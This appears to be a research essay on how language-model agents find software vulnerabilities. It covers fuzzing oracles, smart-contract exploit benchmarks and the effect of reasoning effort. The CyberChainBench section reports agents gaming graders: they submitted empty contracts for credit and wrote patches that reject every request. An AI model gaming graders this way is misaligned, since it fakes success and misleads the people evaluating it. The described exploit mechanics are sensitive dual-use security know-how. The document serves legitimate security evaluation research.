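A rule that a model infers normally stays in its reasoning, where nobody can test it. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, June 2026) describes a system that makes the model write its rules down.

Agents can often run code to check a suspected bug, but an agent that wrongly decides a function is safe has no reason to test it. Code-Augur therefore requires the agent to write the assumptions behind its judgment as assertions, which are lines of code that report an error if a condition is false. A fuzzer then searches for an input that makes an assertion fail.

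The main example comes from Little CMS, a library that converts colors between formats. One record states how many color channels each pixel has in the input, and another implies how many the library should expect. The two numbers must match. In simplified form:

```
create_transform(format, space):
    if not compatible(format, space): reject
    assert format.channels == space.channels    # the agent's assumption
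    prepare the conversion

compatible(format, space):
    if format.model == ANY: return true
    return format.model == space.model
```

The code's compatibility check accepts any format marked `ANY` without comparing anything, but an agent that reads it concludes that the channel counts will match. An attacker can supply a color profile that declares 13 channels when the library expects one. Nothing visibly goes wrong until a different function tries to read 13 channels from a four-byte buffer and runs past its end.

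The fuzzer can trigger the assertion more easily than the eventual memory error. It only has to make the two numbers differ, while the memory error also requires getting the bad profile through the rest of the conversion.

An alarm means either that the program has a vulnerability or that the agent's assumption was wrong. The agent has to decide which, and if the assumption was wrong, it revises the assertion and the fuzzer tries again. Luo and colleagues tested Code-Augur on two benchmarks with two language models. Code-Augur found between 34% and 370% more bugs than Claude Code and Atlantis, which won the AI Cyber Challenge run by the US defense agency DARPA. It also found 22 new vulnerabilities in open-source projects, and developers have fixed or confirmed 16 of them.

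Two differences may explain why this success contrasts with Anthropic's fuzzing results. In Code-Augur, the fuzzer supplements an agent that also reports bugs from its own reading of the code. The Little CMS flaw ends in an illegal memory access, which a memory checker can confirm, whereas Anthropic's benchmark consisted of logic bugs.

The same method would give ambiguous results on the invoice endpoint with no checks. An agent might add an assertion that the logged-in user belongs to the invoice's organization, and a fuzzer with two test accounts could easily make it fail. The same failure would reveal a vulnerability in a private billing system but a mistaken assumption in the city's public register. To tell the two apart, the agent would have to know whether the owner wanted the invoices to be public.

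### Rules that the code does not contain

Hellerstein (2026), in *No Room for Bugs*, divides bugs into those that break universal rules, such as memory safety, and those that break rules specific to one program, such as "every voter can only vote once". Most authorization rules are specific to one program, but so is the rule about channels in Little CMS. For a language model, whether a rule is universal matters less than whether the model can recover it from something it can read.

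| Rule | Where a reader can find it |
|---|---|
| A program must not use memory it has released | General knowledge of programming |
| A PNG image has at least one row | The published standard |
| The two channel counts in Little CMS must match | Other parts of the library |
| Only members of an organization may delete its invoices | The endpoint's own check, which covers the wrong object |
| Only a draft's owner may publish it | A separate package |
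| Only people with the role of "owner" may see invoices | The company's decision, unless somebody has written it down |

Most of the rules in Anthropic's benchmark appear to be possible to infer, since Mythos 5.2 found 15 of the 21 bugs without being told the rule. The number of such rules could be lower if the model remembered some of the bugs, or higher if it missed bugs whose rules could be inferred. The four projects also implement public formats or a documented query language, and the developers' patches established the correct behavior.

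A permission policy can be impossible to recover from code. A model given only the invoice endpoint has no basis for judging the billing system and the city's register differently, so it will be wrong about one of them however well it reasons. In practice it would also have names, comments, tests and documentation. These often allow a good guess, but they may be missing or out of date.

Severity ratings give some evidence of how models handle facts outside the code. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 14 of 27 findings had the wrong severity rating, 13 of them too high. It notes that severity depends on privilege boundaries and on how people deploy the software, which are hard to determine from source code.

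Anthropic's results without the invariant therefore apply best to authorization flaws where the code reveals a rule and then breaks it. Yang and colleagues' search showed that these are common in web applications, but about as many of the flaws they found involved no check at all. To find those, a model must first infer that the object needs protection. Sometimes that is easy, because hardly any application owner would want strangers to delete other people's access tokens. With invoices, profiles or shared documents, the need for protection can depend on the application.

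The near-perfect scores with the invariant suggest that written policies could help a great deal, but probably less than the invariant did here. Anthropic supplied the one rule each program broke. A company's policy would contain many rules, most of which its software follows, and might omit the one the software breaks. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, see the same difficulty in formal verification, which their company sells. A proof shows only that a program satisfies its specification, and as language models make proofs easier to produce, more of the remaining work is deciding what to specify.

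Anthropic's grading method could be adapted to measure how many authorization flaws a model misses because it doesn't know an application's rules. A grader could send the same request, from a user who should not have access, to the vulnerable and patched versions of a web application and compare the responses. Researchers could run the test with and without giving the model the application's full policy, then compare how many flaws it misses in each case.

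## Why flaws that can be checked automatically show the largest gains

Anthropic could grade its logic-bug experiment automatically by comparing patched and unpatched software, but someone searching for new flaws has no patch. A memory checker can confirm a memory error without one, but a person usually has to judge a report of a missing permission check.

Differences in how easily flaws can be checked may explain why memory-safety flaws are overrepresented in counts of AI-found flaws, even if models reason equally well about logic flaws. People can confirm a crash easily, so they search for crashes and publish what they find. An automatic check also filters out false reports, lets a model make thousands of attempts, and can supply a training signal.

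### How two large campaigns confirmed their findings

In February 2026, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. They gave the model a virtual computer with the projects' code, debuggers and fuzzers, but no special instructions. They searched for memory corruption because such flaws "can be validated with relative ease", whereas a program with a logic error keeps working.

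Anthropic's team watched for crashes and used memory checkers to catch illegal accesses that didn't cause one. Claude then removed duplicates and ranked the remaining crashes. Finally, a member of the team or an outside researcher validated each flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws*. The team wasn't looking for logic flaws, so the total of 500 flaws isn't evidence that Opus 4.6 was worse at finding them.

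Some of these flaws also took more than pattern matching to find. CGIF, a library for GIF images, was written on the assumption that compressed data would never be larger than the original. Claude worked out that filling the compression algorithm's symbol table adds extra markers to the output, which can overflow its buffer. A fuzzer could run every line of the library without triggering this overflow. Like many logic flaws, this one came from a mistaken assumption in a particular program, but it caused a memory error that a tool could detect.

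In late October 2026, Anthropic's scanner for open-source projects sent 372 reports to pancake, the maintainer of radare2, a program for analyzing compiled software. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) describes reports with crash logs and reproducers, which are files or steps that trigger a flaw. pancake could test every report and spotted no false positives.

The reports included authentication bypasses and logic flaws, though pancake doesn't say how many. In one, a malicious file could make a radare2 tool run shell commands even with its sandbox option turned on. A memory checker wouldn't detect this, but a reproducer can still demonstrate the flaw, because the sandbox option makes it clear that the file shouldn't be able to run those commands.

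The reports contained no false positives after Anthropic's system had tested them, but that doesn't show how many wrong guesses the model made first. In April 2026, Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* similarly criticized Anthropic for publishing how often reviewers agreed with an earlier Mythos model's severity ratings, but not how often that model's unfiltered output was wrong.

### What a 1% hit rate costs

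Suppose a model produces 10,000 reports, of which 100 are real flaws. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues report in *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing* that expert review took an average of an hour per suspected bug. At that rate, checking every report by hand would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

A perfect oracle automatically filters out the 9,900 false reports, so people review only the 100 real ones. The table shows the cost per real flaw, assuming review costs $100 an hour and each automatic test costs 10 cents.

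| Share of reports that are real | Cost per real flaw without an oracle | Cost per real flaw with an oracle |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,100 | $210 |
| 10% | $1,010 | $111 |
| 75% | $135 | $101 |

At a 1% hit rate, the oracle cuts the cost by a factor of almost 50, but it has to be very accurate. If it accepted 1% of the false reports, about half the reports that reached a person would be false. If it accepted 10%, which might be a respectable error rate for a second language model acting as judge, more than 90% would be false.

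An oracle saves much less work when most of a model's reports are already correct. In Semgrep's August 2026 test, Claude Opus 5 was right in about 76% of its IDOR reports with only a prompt, but it missed more than 60% of the known flaws. The work of sorting through false reports therefore explains the scarcity of authorization findings better for the models of 2025 than for those of late 2026. An oracle could still help a newer model indirectly, by making it practical to report doubtful cases too.

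### Thousands of attempts

An oracle also makes unreliable models useful. A model with a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw on each attempt has a 63% chance of finding it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A program can run all 500 and keep one that works. Without an oracle, somebody has to pick the correct report from hundreds of wrong ones, as Heelan did with o3's output on ksmbd.

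The calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but some models repeat the same mistakes, as GPT-5.5 did in its scans of Semgrep's hardest repository. More attempts would help these models little unless the prompt or the search changed.

Feedback during an attempt may matter more than the number of attempts. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. The agents typically made many requests to the model without stealing anything. Once they understood the flaw, often after testing it with a small sum, they took nearly all the available money within a few more steps.

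However, an oracle can only confirm an attack that the model constructs. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results from ExploitGym, in which agents attack 898 known flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. Each agent had two hours to retrieve a secret value that only a successful attack could reach. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded through the intended flaw in 15 cases and the newer Claude Mythos Preview in 157. Both models could check their work in the same way, so the check does not explain the tenfold improvement.

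### A signal for training

Reasoning models learn from tasks that a program can grade, and a program could check for a crash just as it checks the answer to a mathematics problem. A model could search for a flaw, run its input, and receive a reward if a memory checker detected an error. Training on permission flaws would require somebody to specify who may do what in each application.

The evidence here is indirect, because AI companies publish little about the security tasks they use in training. If training on checkable tasks were the main cause of recent gains, models should have improved much less on logic bugs that can't be checked automatically. Yet in Anthropic's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of 21 logic bugs without the rule, and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Gains on memory errors, which the experiment didn't include, may have been larger still. But the result suggests either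 that skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to logic bugs, or that something else caused much of the improvement.

A grader can also reward the wrong behavior. An early version of CyberChainBench gave partial credit for any exploit that compiled, and agents earned it by submitting empty contracts. When the benchmark rewarded patches only for stopping an attack, agents inserted a command that rejected every request. Huang and colleagues then required that past legitimate transactions still work. Under this requirement, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped the attack in 98.9% of cases but preserved normal use in only 1.1%. These agents were being tested, not trained, but training with the same faulty graders would presumably reinforce this behavior.

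### Smart contracts: logic flaws with a clear test

Smart contracts are a good test of the argument from oracles because their flaws are mostly logic errors, but a program can detect theft. None of the attack categories in CyberChainBench consists of memory errors. Of its 541 real attacks, 32% involved accounting errors, 23% price manipulation, 18% access control, 17% poor input validation and 9% reentrancy, in which an attacker calls back into a contract before it has finished updating its records.

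In 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues built SCONE-bench, a benchmark of 405 smart contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. For each contract, the benchmark software copies the blockchain as it was at a chosen moment and runs the copy in isolation. The agent receives the contract's source code, a million units of the blockchain's currency, and tools for writing and testing an attack. It has an hour to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. The agent passes if running the script increases the agent's balance by at least 0.1 units.

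The team gave ten models eight attempts at each of 405 contracts, and together the models exploited 207. To limit the effect of memorization, the team also looked at contracts attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 exploited 13 of 20 of these (65%). Xiao and colleagues report that success on the newer attacks rose from 2% to 56% in a year, although the 56% figure combines three models.

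They then ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two new ones, a hit rate of 0.07%. One was an access-control flaw in a contract that collected trading fees for the creators of new tokens. A simplified version might look like this:

```
withdraw_fees(token, recipient):
    if token.beneficiary is set and recipient != token.beneficiary: refuse
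    send the token's fees to recipient
```

The check works if the token's creator has named a beneficiary. If the creator left that field empty, anyone could name themselves as the recipient and take the fees. Four days after the agent found the flaw, a real attacker used it to take about $1,000.

GPT-5's search cost $3,476 and found two exploits worth a total of $3,694, an average profit of $109 per exploit. The search was profitable only because a program checked the results. If one run in ten had produced a convincing false report, a person would have needed 285 hours to check those reports at an hour each.

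The balance test also supplies a rule, which is that strangers shouldn't take a contract's money. Owners almost never want that to happen, whatever the contract is for, so the researchers didn't need to know each contract's policy. The test is only an approximation, though. Arbitrage, or profiting from price differences between markets, can increase a balance without breaking any rule, so the team set the 0.1 minimum to exclude small trades of this kind. A test can also miss real theft. *V2E* (2026) found that fixed rules for detecting profit overlooked some transfers of value because contracts hold so many kinds of asset.

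### Later results on smart contracts

EVMbench, from OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm, tests agents on finding, fixing and exploiting flaws from 40 audits, most of them from open competitions among independent auditors. In the current version, with 117 flaws, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 71.0% on exploitation, up from 33.3% for GPT-5 about six months earlier, according to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026). For the first release, The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities* reports best scores of 45.6% for finding flaws and 41.5% for fixing them.

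OpenAI notes that agents do best at exploitation, where they can keep trying until they have taken all the money, while in detection they sometimes stop after one flaw. This is weaker support for the argument from oracles than it looks, because the tasks used different flaws. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reports a rerun of the first release in which the detection task covered 120 flaws and the exploitation task covered a selected 24. The audit labels also contain errors. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart contract auditing company, found that at least four of the supposedly severe flaws weren't exploitable in practice.

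Peng and colleagues also tested agents on 22 attacks that happened after the models' release. The best agent identified the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases the team could grade. But none of the five agents they asked to exploit the flaws succeeded on any of the 22, even with six hours for each. On these cases, having a checkable goal was not enough for agents to succeed. They did better at identifying flaws, the task without an oracle, because naming a flaw is easier than carrying out a profitable attack.

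The results for exploitation vary widely:

| Test | Flaws | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues, 2025 | 20 contracts attacked after June 1, 2025 | 13 exploited, by Claude Opus 4.5 |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | A selection of EVMbench flaws | Score of 71.0%, by GPT-5.3-Codex |
| Peng and colleagues, March 2026 | 22 attacks after mid-February 2026 | None exploited |
| Cheng and colleagues, May 2026 | 12 exploits reported after January 1, 2026 | All 12 exploited, by Claude Mythos Preview |
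| Huang and colleagues, June 2026 | 200 past attacks, with the flaw's type and function given | 43.7% of the original profit on average, by GPT-5.5 |

(For the last row, an agent that took more than the original attacker received no extra credit.)

The zero in the table probably reflects the setup more than the models' limits. One of the five agents used Claude Opus 4.6, a newer model than the one that exploited 13 of 20 contracts in SCONE-bench. Agents in SCONE-bench had starting money, information about the tokens, a tool for finding the best trades, and eight attempts. Peng and colleagues' agents had to gather the information and obtain the tokens themselves. Mythos Preview's perfect score came from the easier SCONE-bench setup and covers only 12 contracts, so its 95% Wilson interval runs from 76% to 100%.

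Knowing where to look still matters even when an agent can automatically check whether an attack worked. Peng and colleagues cite an EVMbench experiment in which human hints raised an agent's exploitation score from 65.2% to 95.7%. The agent could check for stolen funds with or without hints, but a failed attack doesn't show which part of the contract to examine next.

CyberChainBench comes close to comparing models with and without an oracle. GPT-5.5 scored 37.5% on detection, where it couldn't test an attack, and 43.7% on exploitation, where it could. But the exploitation task also named the type of flaw and the vulnerable function, so the two scores don't show how much testing alone helped. Researchers could measure that by letting agents test attacks during the detection task without giving them hints.

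Automatic checks may make scores less sensitive to memorization. Claude Opus 4.7's detection score fell from 36.3% on older attacks to 20.9% on attacks from 2025 or later, while its exploitation score fell only from 44.9% to 38.8%. Huang and colleagues suggest that a model can recall from published accounts which function had the flaw, but still has to write a working attack.

These results support the claim that models can make large gains on logic flaws when a program can check for success. They don't show that the check caused the gains, because smart contracts also have an obvious rule to test. In a program that holds money, a function that lets anyone take it is almost certainly wrong, while a function that lets anyone read an invoice may not be. Peng and colleagues found that missing access controls were among the easiest flaws to detect, even though the detection task had no oracle.

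### When a model writes its own test

Most software has nothing as convenient to check as a bank balance. In work that Anthropic published in January 2026, Maaz and colleagues had a model write the oracle. They used property-based testing, but had the model, not a programmer, state the properties the code should have.

The agent reads a Python package's code and documentation, proposes properties the code should have, and writes tests for them. When a test fails, the agent checks whether the code or the test is at fault before reporting a bug. For example, a function in one Amazon library splits a dictionary (a table of names and values) into pieces. The agent proposed the property that the pieces should add up to the original. The test failed because the function returned the first piece over and over, and the developers accepted a fix.

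In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) ran the agent with Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 packages. It produced 984 reports at an average cost of $5.56. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 of the reports and judged 56% to be real bugs and 32% to be worth reporting. Claude then ranked all the reports, and 18 of the 21 with the highest score were real bugs.

The team estimates a cost of $9.93 per real bug, excluding the cost of human review. That is probably too low for a full set of reports, because the 50 reports came from the top 80% of an earlier ranking. If none of the reports in the bottom 20% were real, the cost would be about $12.40 per real bug.

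The two reviewers often disagreed at first, even though every report came with a failing test. Their initial agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.31, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A failing test proves that the code and the property conflict, but not which one is wrong.

In one case, the agent assumed that a function for calculating the date of Easter should always return a Sunday. It didn't for some years in the Julian calendar, and the maintainers replied that this was intentional. In another, the agent expected an object called `LookupDict` to behave like an ordinary Python dictionary, as its name and structure suggested, but a maintainer had already explained in 2022 that it wasn't meant to.

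The contrast with radare2, where pancake found no false positives among 372 reports, fits the argument from oracles. But a newer model and a more elaborate system produced those reports, so the better oracle can't explain the whole difference.

### What an automatic test cannot supply

An automatic test can confirm that one user read another's data, but the owner may have intended to allow that. XBOW's agents infer the intended rules from what each role can do in normal use, and CyberChainBench does something similar by replaying legitimate transactions. Neither method helps when past behavior doesn't reveal the policy.

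The argument from oracles is therefore a good explanation of why campaigns report so many memory errors, but a weaker explanation of the models' abilities. It doesn't show that models would do equally well on permission flaws if somebody built a testing system for them, because for many of those flaws the test would require the rule that is missing.

Models can also misjudge logic when the rule is clear. EVMbench includes Sequence, a wallet that must verify the right signatures before it acts. None of Peng and colleagues' 26 agent configurations found either of Sequence's two flaws. One flaw let a caller bypass a safeguard called the checkpointer by chaining signatures together. Claude Opus 4.6 examined both the checkpointer and chained signatures and declared them secure. A wallet clearly shouldn't accept a request without proper authorization, but the model misjudged whether the code enforced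 that rule.

The faulty compatibility check in Little CMS, which Luo and colleagues used to illustrate Code-Augur, can mislead a model in the same way. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier*, a blog post about that work, explains that a fuzzer on its own also struggles there because the mismatched channel numbers cause no error at first, so nothing steers the fuzzer toward that input. Once the model writes down its rule, the fuzzer can measure how close each input comes to breaking it. But if the model misunderstands what the code is for, the rule will contain the same misunderstanding.

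A patch can also pass a crash test without fixing the underlying bug, as Pogorelec (2026) reports of AI-written patches in *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem*. pancake found that many of the patches supplied with the radare2 reports treated the symptom, overlooked design decisions or left similar bugs in nearby code.

Human developers make the same mistake. In GPSD, a program that reads data from satellite navigation receivers, they fixed a buffer overflow by limiting a loop in one function, and memory checkers stopped reporting errors. Code-Augur had written a broader rule, that the number of visible satellites must stay below the capacity of the array that stores them. The program still violated this rule, because about ten other parts copied the number from incoming data without checking it. Over the next four months, the same rule exposed more incomplete fixes, and the developers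 eventually realized that the array was too small.

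## Whether longer reasoning itself produces the gain

Between 2024 and 2026, developers built stronger base models (models before any reasoning training) and trained them to reason. Over the same period, users let the models use more computation for each answer, and engineers gave them better scaffolds.

Comparing an old model with a new one measures the combined effect of everything that changed between them. In Anthropic's test of nine models on logic bugs, the best odds of finding a bug rose fiftyfold in about fourteen months. Anthropic used the same review method throughout, so the scaffold probably didn't cause the rise. But any one of the other three changes could account for all of it, or each could have multiplied the odds by about 3.7.

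The length of a model's reasoning also doesn't show whether longer reasoning produces the gain, because models reason longer on hard cases, as they probably did in *DREA*. The most useful experiments change only one of the four factors.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its sibling V3

DeepSeek made R1 by adding reasoning training to the base model behind V3, an ordinary chat model, so the two are the same size and share most of their training. *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, April 2025) compares them, along with five smaller pairs in which the reasoning model is a Qwen or Llama model that DeepSeek trained on R1's output. The researchers prompted every model to analyze the code step by step, so the test compares models trained to reason with models only prompted to do so.

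The study, which was mainly about context, argued that models had looked no better than guessing because researchers showed them isolated functions. It therefore also gave them the functions that each target function calls, type definitions and global variables, for an average of about 13,000 tokens. A vulnerable function counted as found only if GPT-4o judged that the model had explained the cause correctly. On 400 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, most models were right 50–55% of the time with the function alone. With context, R1 was right 67% of the time and judged both versions correctly in 37% of pairs, compared with 25% for coin flips.

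The scoring changed along with the context, so that improvement doesn't measure the effect of context alone. Under the new rules, a false alarm about patched code didn't count if it concerned a different problem. The prompt also described the right type of flaw and marked suspicious lines, which nobody could do in a real search. The context left out the functions that call the target, where a program may check permissions.

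In later work on context, *DREA* found a large benefit for one model, but *Vulnerability Detection with Interprocedural Context in Multiple Languages* found none overall. The 2025 scores are also out of date. By 2026, Claude Code with a small DeepSeek model judged both versions correctly for about 80% of the endpoints in Yang and colleagues' test, although that was a different task.

R1 was no better than V3 at recognizing patched functions. Li and colleagues read the explanations for patched functions on which the two models disagreed. V3 had raised the false alarm in 16 cases and R1 in 21, a difference that could easily be chance. V3 overlooked the patch completely in six of its 16 errors, and R1 in only two of its 21. But in six cases R1 reached the right answer and then changed it, so rechecking, which reasoning training encourages, can also introduce mistakes.

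The table gives the best F1 score any model achieved on each of the seven classes with 50 pairs. The shares are averages for real vulnerabilities in the datasets the researchers drew on.

| Class | Share of real flaws | Best F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect calculation | 5.8% | 71% |
| Resource control, including memory errors | 56.2% | 70% |
| Control flow | 5.8% | 68% |
| Coding standards, including null pointers | 7.7% | 67% |
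| Access control | 6.8% | 61% |
| Improper neutralization, including injection | 7.3% | 61% |
| Handling of exceptional conditions | 7.0% | 48% |

Access control scored exactly the same as injection and about ten points below memory errors, though with 50 pairs in each class that ten-point difference could be chance. Larger models did clearly better than smaller ones in the top four classes, but model size had no significant effect on access control or injection. So in early 2025, stronger base models didn't reliably improve results on either authorization or injection.

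Li and colleagues report that reasoning models did much better than their non-reasoning siblings on control-flow flaws such as infinite loops, moderately better on resource control and only slightly better on injection. They don't describe the effect on access control, and give each model's score for it only in a chart.

Tests outside security show a similar pattern. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) found that reasoning models beat ordinary ones on four of six benchmarks, mostly on tasks that reward step-by-step calculation. Ordinary models scored higher on LogiQA2, 58.4% to 54.1%. The paper classifies LogiQA2 as pattern matching, which is debatable because its questions test verbal logic.

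### Changing only the effort

The simplest way to make a model reason more is to instruct it to. Mukhtar and colleagues tested three small models on three datasets, with and without an instruction to think step by step. The instruction raised the F1 score in all nine combinations, by 6 to 25 points.

Newer models have an effort setting that controls how long they reason. Li and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at low, medium and high effort on control-flow, resource-control and injection flaws. It used a little over 500 tokens per answer at low effort, 1,000 at medium and 5,000 at high. Accuracy rose with effort, but using five times as many tokens at high effort as at medium added less than five percentage points. The test used 300 functions, so each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about plus or minus five points, and the gain from medium to high is uncertain.

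*SWE-Test* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) varied an agent's effort. Each of its 60 tasks specifies one branch in a C or C++ program, such as code that runs only when an image has a height of zero, and the agent must write an input that makes the program take that branch. In one version of the task, the agent can ask a checker how close its latest input came. The table shows how many tasks the model GLM-5.1 completed in Claude Code.

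| | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 15 (25%) | 17 (28%) | 23 (38%) |
| Without feedback | 4 (7%) | 2 (3%) | 11 (18%) |

High reasoning effort did best both with and without feedback, but the evidence is modest. If effort made no difference, gaps at least as large as those between low and high effort would occur about 17% of the time with feedback and 10% without it (two-sided Fisher's exact test).

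Feedback helped at least as much as effort. At low effort, feedback raised completed tasks from 4 to 15, while high effort without feedback resulted in 11. The scaffold mattered even more. With feedback, Qwen3.7-Max completed 30% of the tasks in Claude Code, 13% in Qwen Coder, 2% in Codex and none in Terminus 2, a general-purpose scaffold. A comparison between two models in different scaffolds could therefore show a large difference unrelated to reasoning.

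Longer reasoning seems to have helped GLM-5.1 with code it had already found, but not with finding that code. With feedback, the number of tasks in which it reached the right function but couldn't satisfy the condition on the branch fell from 32 at low effort to 23 at high effort. It failed to reach the function in 13 tasks at low effort and 14 at high effort. Semgrep thinks models miss IDORs mainly because they never examine the relevant endpoints. If the same pattern holds for web applications, more effort would do little to fix this.

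### One long answer or several short ones

Extra computation can go into one longer chain of reasoning or into several separate attempts. Li and colleagues compared the two with a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. To lengthen the reasoning, they made the model continue by adding the word "Wait" where it was about to stop. To test separate attempts, they collected three, five or eight answers and took the majority verdict.

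Forcing the model to extend its answer from about 1,000 to 2,000 tokens raised accuracy by at most three points. Beyond that, accuracy fell and eventually dropped below its starting level, because the model became more reluctant to call anything vulnerable. Past 4,000 tokens, it often repeated itself. Taking a majority vote across several answers avoided this loss of recall, and accuracy generally rose with the number of answers, except on injection flaws. These results may not apply to later models with their own effort settings, because forcing a model to continue is different from training it to use a longer chain of reasoning well.

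Raising a model's reasoning effort may have partly the same effect as giving it more attempts. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) tested 21 models on general tasks, with four attempts at each. Higher effort mainly increased the share of tasks that a model got right on all four attempts. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, that share rose from 35.3% to 67.6%, while the share of tasks with at least one success stayed close to 100%. Because the models could already solve these tasks some of the time at any effort setting, the results can't show whether more effort lets a model solve problems it otherwise never would.

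The gain also depended on the kind of task. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low cut its share of perfect results by 42 percentage points on mathematics and algorithms, but by only 3 on vision.

Voting works when a model is usually right, but it discards rare discoveries. If a model finds a flaw in 8% of its runs, as o3 did with the Kerberos flaw in ksmbd, a majority of eight runs would report the flaw less than once in 6,000 tries. Keeping such a discovery requires an oracle to confirm it, which authorization flaws usually lack.

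### Training small models to explain flaws

Researchers can also train copies of a small model in different ways and compare the results. This separates the effect of reasoning training from that of the base model's strength, which comparisons between commercial releases can't do.

*R2Vul* (Weyssow, Li and colleagues, 2025) did this with Qwen2.5-Coder models. A larger model received each function with its correct label and explained why the function was vulnerable or safe. It then wrote a flawed explanation for the opposite verdict. Training made the small models more likely to produce the first kind of explanation and less likely to produce the second. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five programming languages.

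| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step prompt, no extra training | 58% | 64% |
| Training to give only a verdict | 72% | 76% |
| Training on correct explanations | 75% | 74% |
| Training on correct and flawed explanations | 81% | 82% |

Training on both correct and flawed explanations added six to nine points over training on verdicts alone. Training on only correct explanations did not improve the larger model, so writing out reasons was not enough by itself.

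The test doesn't show that the models learned to follow code. Its safe functions were mostly unrelated to the vulnerable ones rather than patched versions of them, so a model could score well by recognizing the kind of function that tends to have flaws. The scores also came from a test set in which half the functions were vulnerable. With ten safe Java functions for every vulnerable one, the smaller model's F1 score on Java fell from 85% to 39%. Weyssow and colleagues report no results by type of flaw.

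Mukhtar and colleagues checked whether such a model could name the type of flaw. On the same dataset, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with the R2Vul method had an F1 score of 69% for detection. It scored 3% for naming the correct CWE type, with every type counted equally.

The researchers' own system, VulReaD, uses a knowledge graph, a database that links terms in the code to types of flaw. The graph shapes the explanations used in training and supplies information when the model answers. VulReaD scored 30% on naming the type of flaw when it had the graph and 5% when it didn't. Most of that gain therefore came from knowledge the researchers supplied, and reasoning training alone contributed little. Access control is one of the graph's 13 broad classes, but the study gives no separate result for it.

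Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling Lightweight Language Models for C/C++ Vulnerabilities*, used their system, FineSec, to train small Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on vulnerable code and explanations written by GPT-4o. They tested the models on 30 types of flaw in five groups. The permissions and access control group includes Missing Authorization and Incorrect Authorization.

The smallest improvements were in cryptography and information leakage, where every model gained less than 26 points. The researchers describe substantial gains in the other four groups, including a significant improvement on permissions for Qwen and Mistral. Average accuracy on memory safety reached 74% after training, but the permission scores appear only in a chart, so it is hard to compare the two gains exactly.

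Wei and colleagues also report that, before training, the models might label a permission flaw as "input validation" in their explanations, the same mistake that *DREA* found in much larger models. After training, they identified the underlying problem, such as an insecure direct object reference.

FineSec can't show that reasoning caused the improvement, because it doesn't include a model trained on the same examples without explanations. It also gives no false-alarm rates by group, so a model that just reported permission flaws more often would appear to have improved. Training also made some results worse, with Mistral's score on null-pointer flaws falling from 98% to 84%.

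CPRVul, the system for C and C++ that also learned from written explanations, had its largest gain on permissions and access control vulnerabilities. Together, the two studies suggest that small models can learn to detect this class as well as others, at least in functions that resemble their training examples.

### What the uneven gains say about familiar patterns

If explained examples improve a model's results on permission flaws, part of its earlier weakness was probably lack of practice, which fits the familiar-pattern explanation. But the model could have learned how to work out who should have access or just what a missing check usually looks like in C, and the improvement alone doesn't show which.

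Training can also make a model flag a pattern too often. *VulnLLM-R* (2025) trained a small model on the reasoning of two larger ones. The small model often flagged possible race conditions in safe code, even though confirming one typically requires running the program.

A transfer test would help separate the two possibilities. Researchers could train one copy of a model on memory errors with explanations and another on the same errors with only verdicts, then test both on permission flaws. If the first copy did better, it would have learned something more general than what a missing check looks like.

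How common a class is doesn't explain its score very well. Li and colleagues conclude that models struggle with rare vulnerabilities, but they count flaws in handling exceptional conditions as rare because the patterns are unusual, even though these make up 7.0% of real flaws. Models scored 23 points higher on incorrect calculation, which makes up 5.8%. They also did no better on injection, one of the best-documented flaws, than on access control. A model's familiarity with a class depends on its training data, and these shares are only an indirect measure of that data, but the results count against the simple explanation that models do worse on a class because it is rare.

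Models also seem less certain about flaws that don't have an obvious pattern. *Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) divided 14 types of flaw into those with a recognizable surface pattern and those that require tracing values or objects through a function. Adding text that suggested a verdict, without changing the code, shifted results by an average of 16.8 points for flaws that require this tracing and 10.5 points for the others. Code with flaws that require tracing looks mostly correct, as does an endpoint that checks the wrong organization, so a misleading comment or description might also sway a model's verdict on that endpoint.

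### The few results on authorization

None of these experiments establishes how much longer reasoning helps with authorization flaws. Li and colleagues left access control out of their tests of reasoning effort, and Shi and colleagues tested only whether agents could construct inputs for C and C++ programs.

The closest comparison is Pinzger and colleagues' test of Claude Opus 5.5 at two effort settings. In their results, more effort widened the gap because it helped with buffer errors but not with access control. But the access-control results differed by only one flaw out of seven, so they are very weak evidence.

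Semgrep's results on IDORs, such as o4-mini finding none at high effort, compare different models. GPT-5.6 led GPT-5.5 at every reasoning level, so a higher effort setting can't fully explain its lead, though the same setting may not mean the same amount of reasoning in both models. Better reasoning training could still have contributed.

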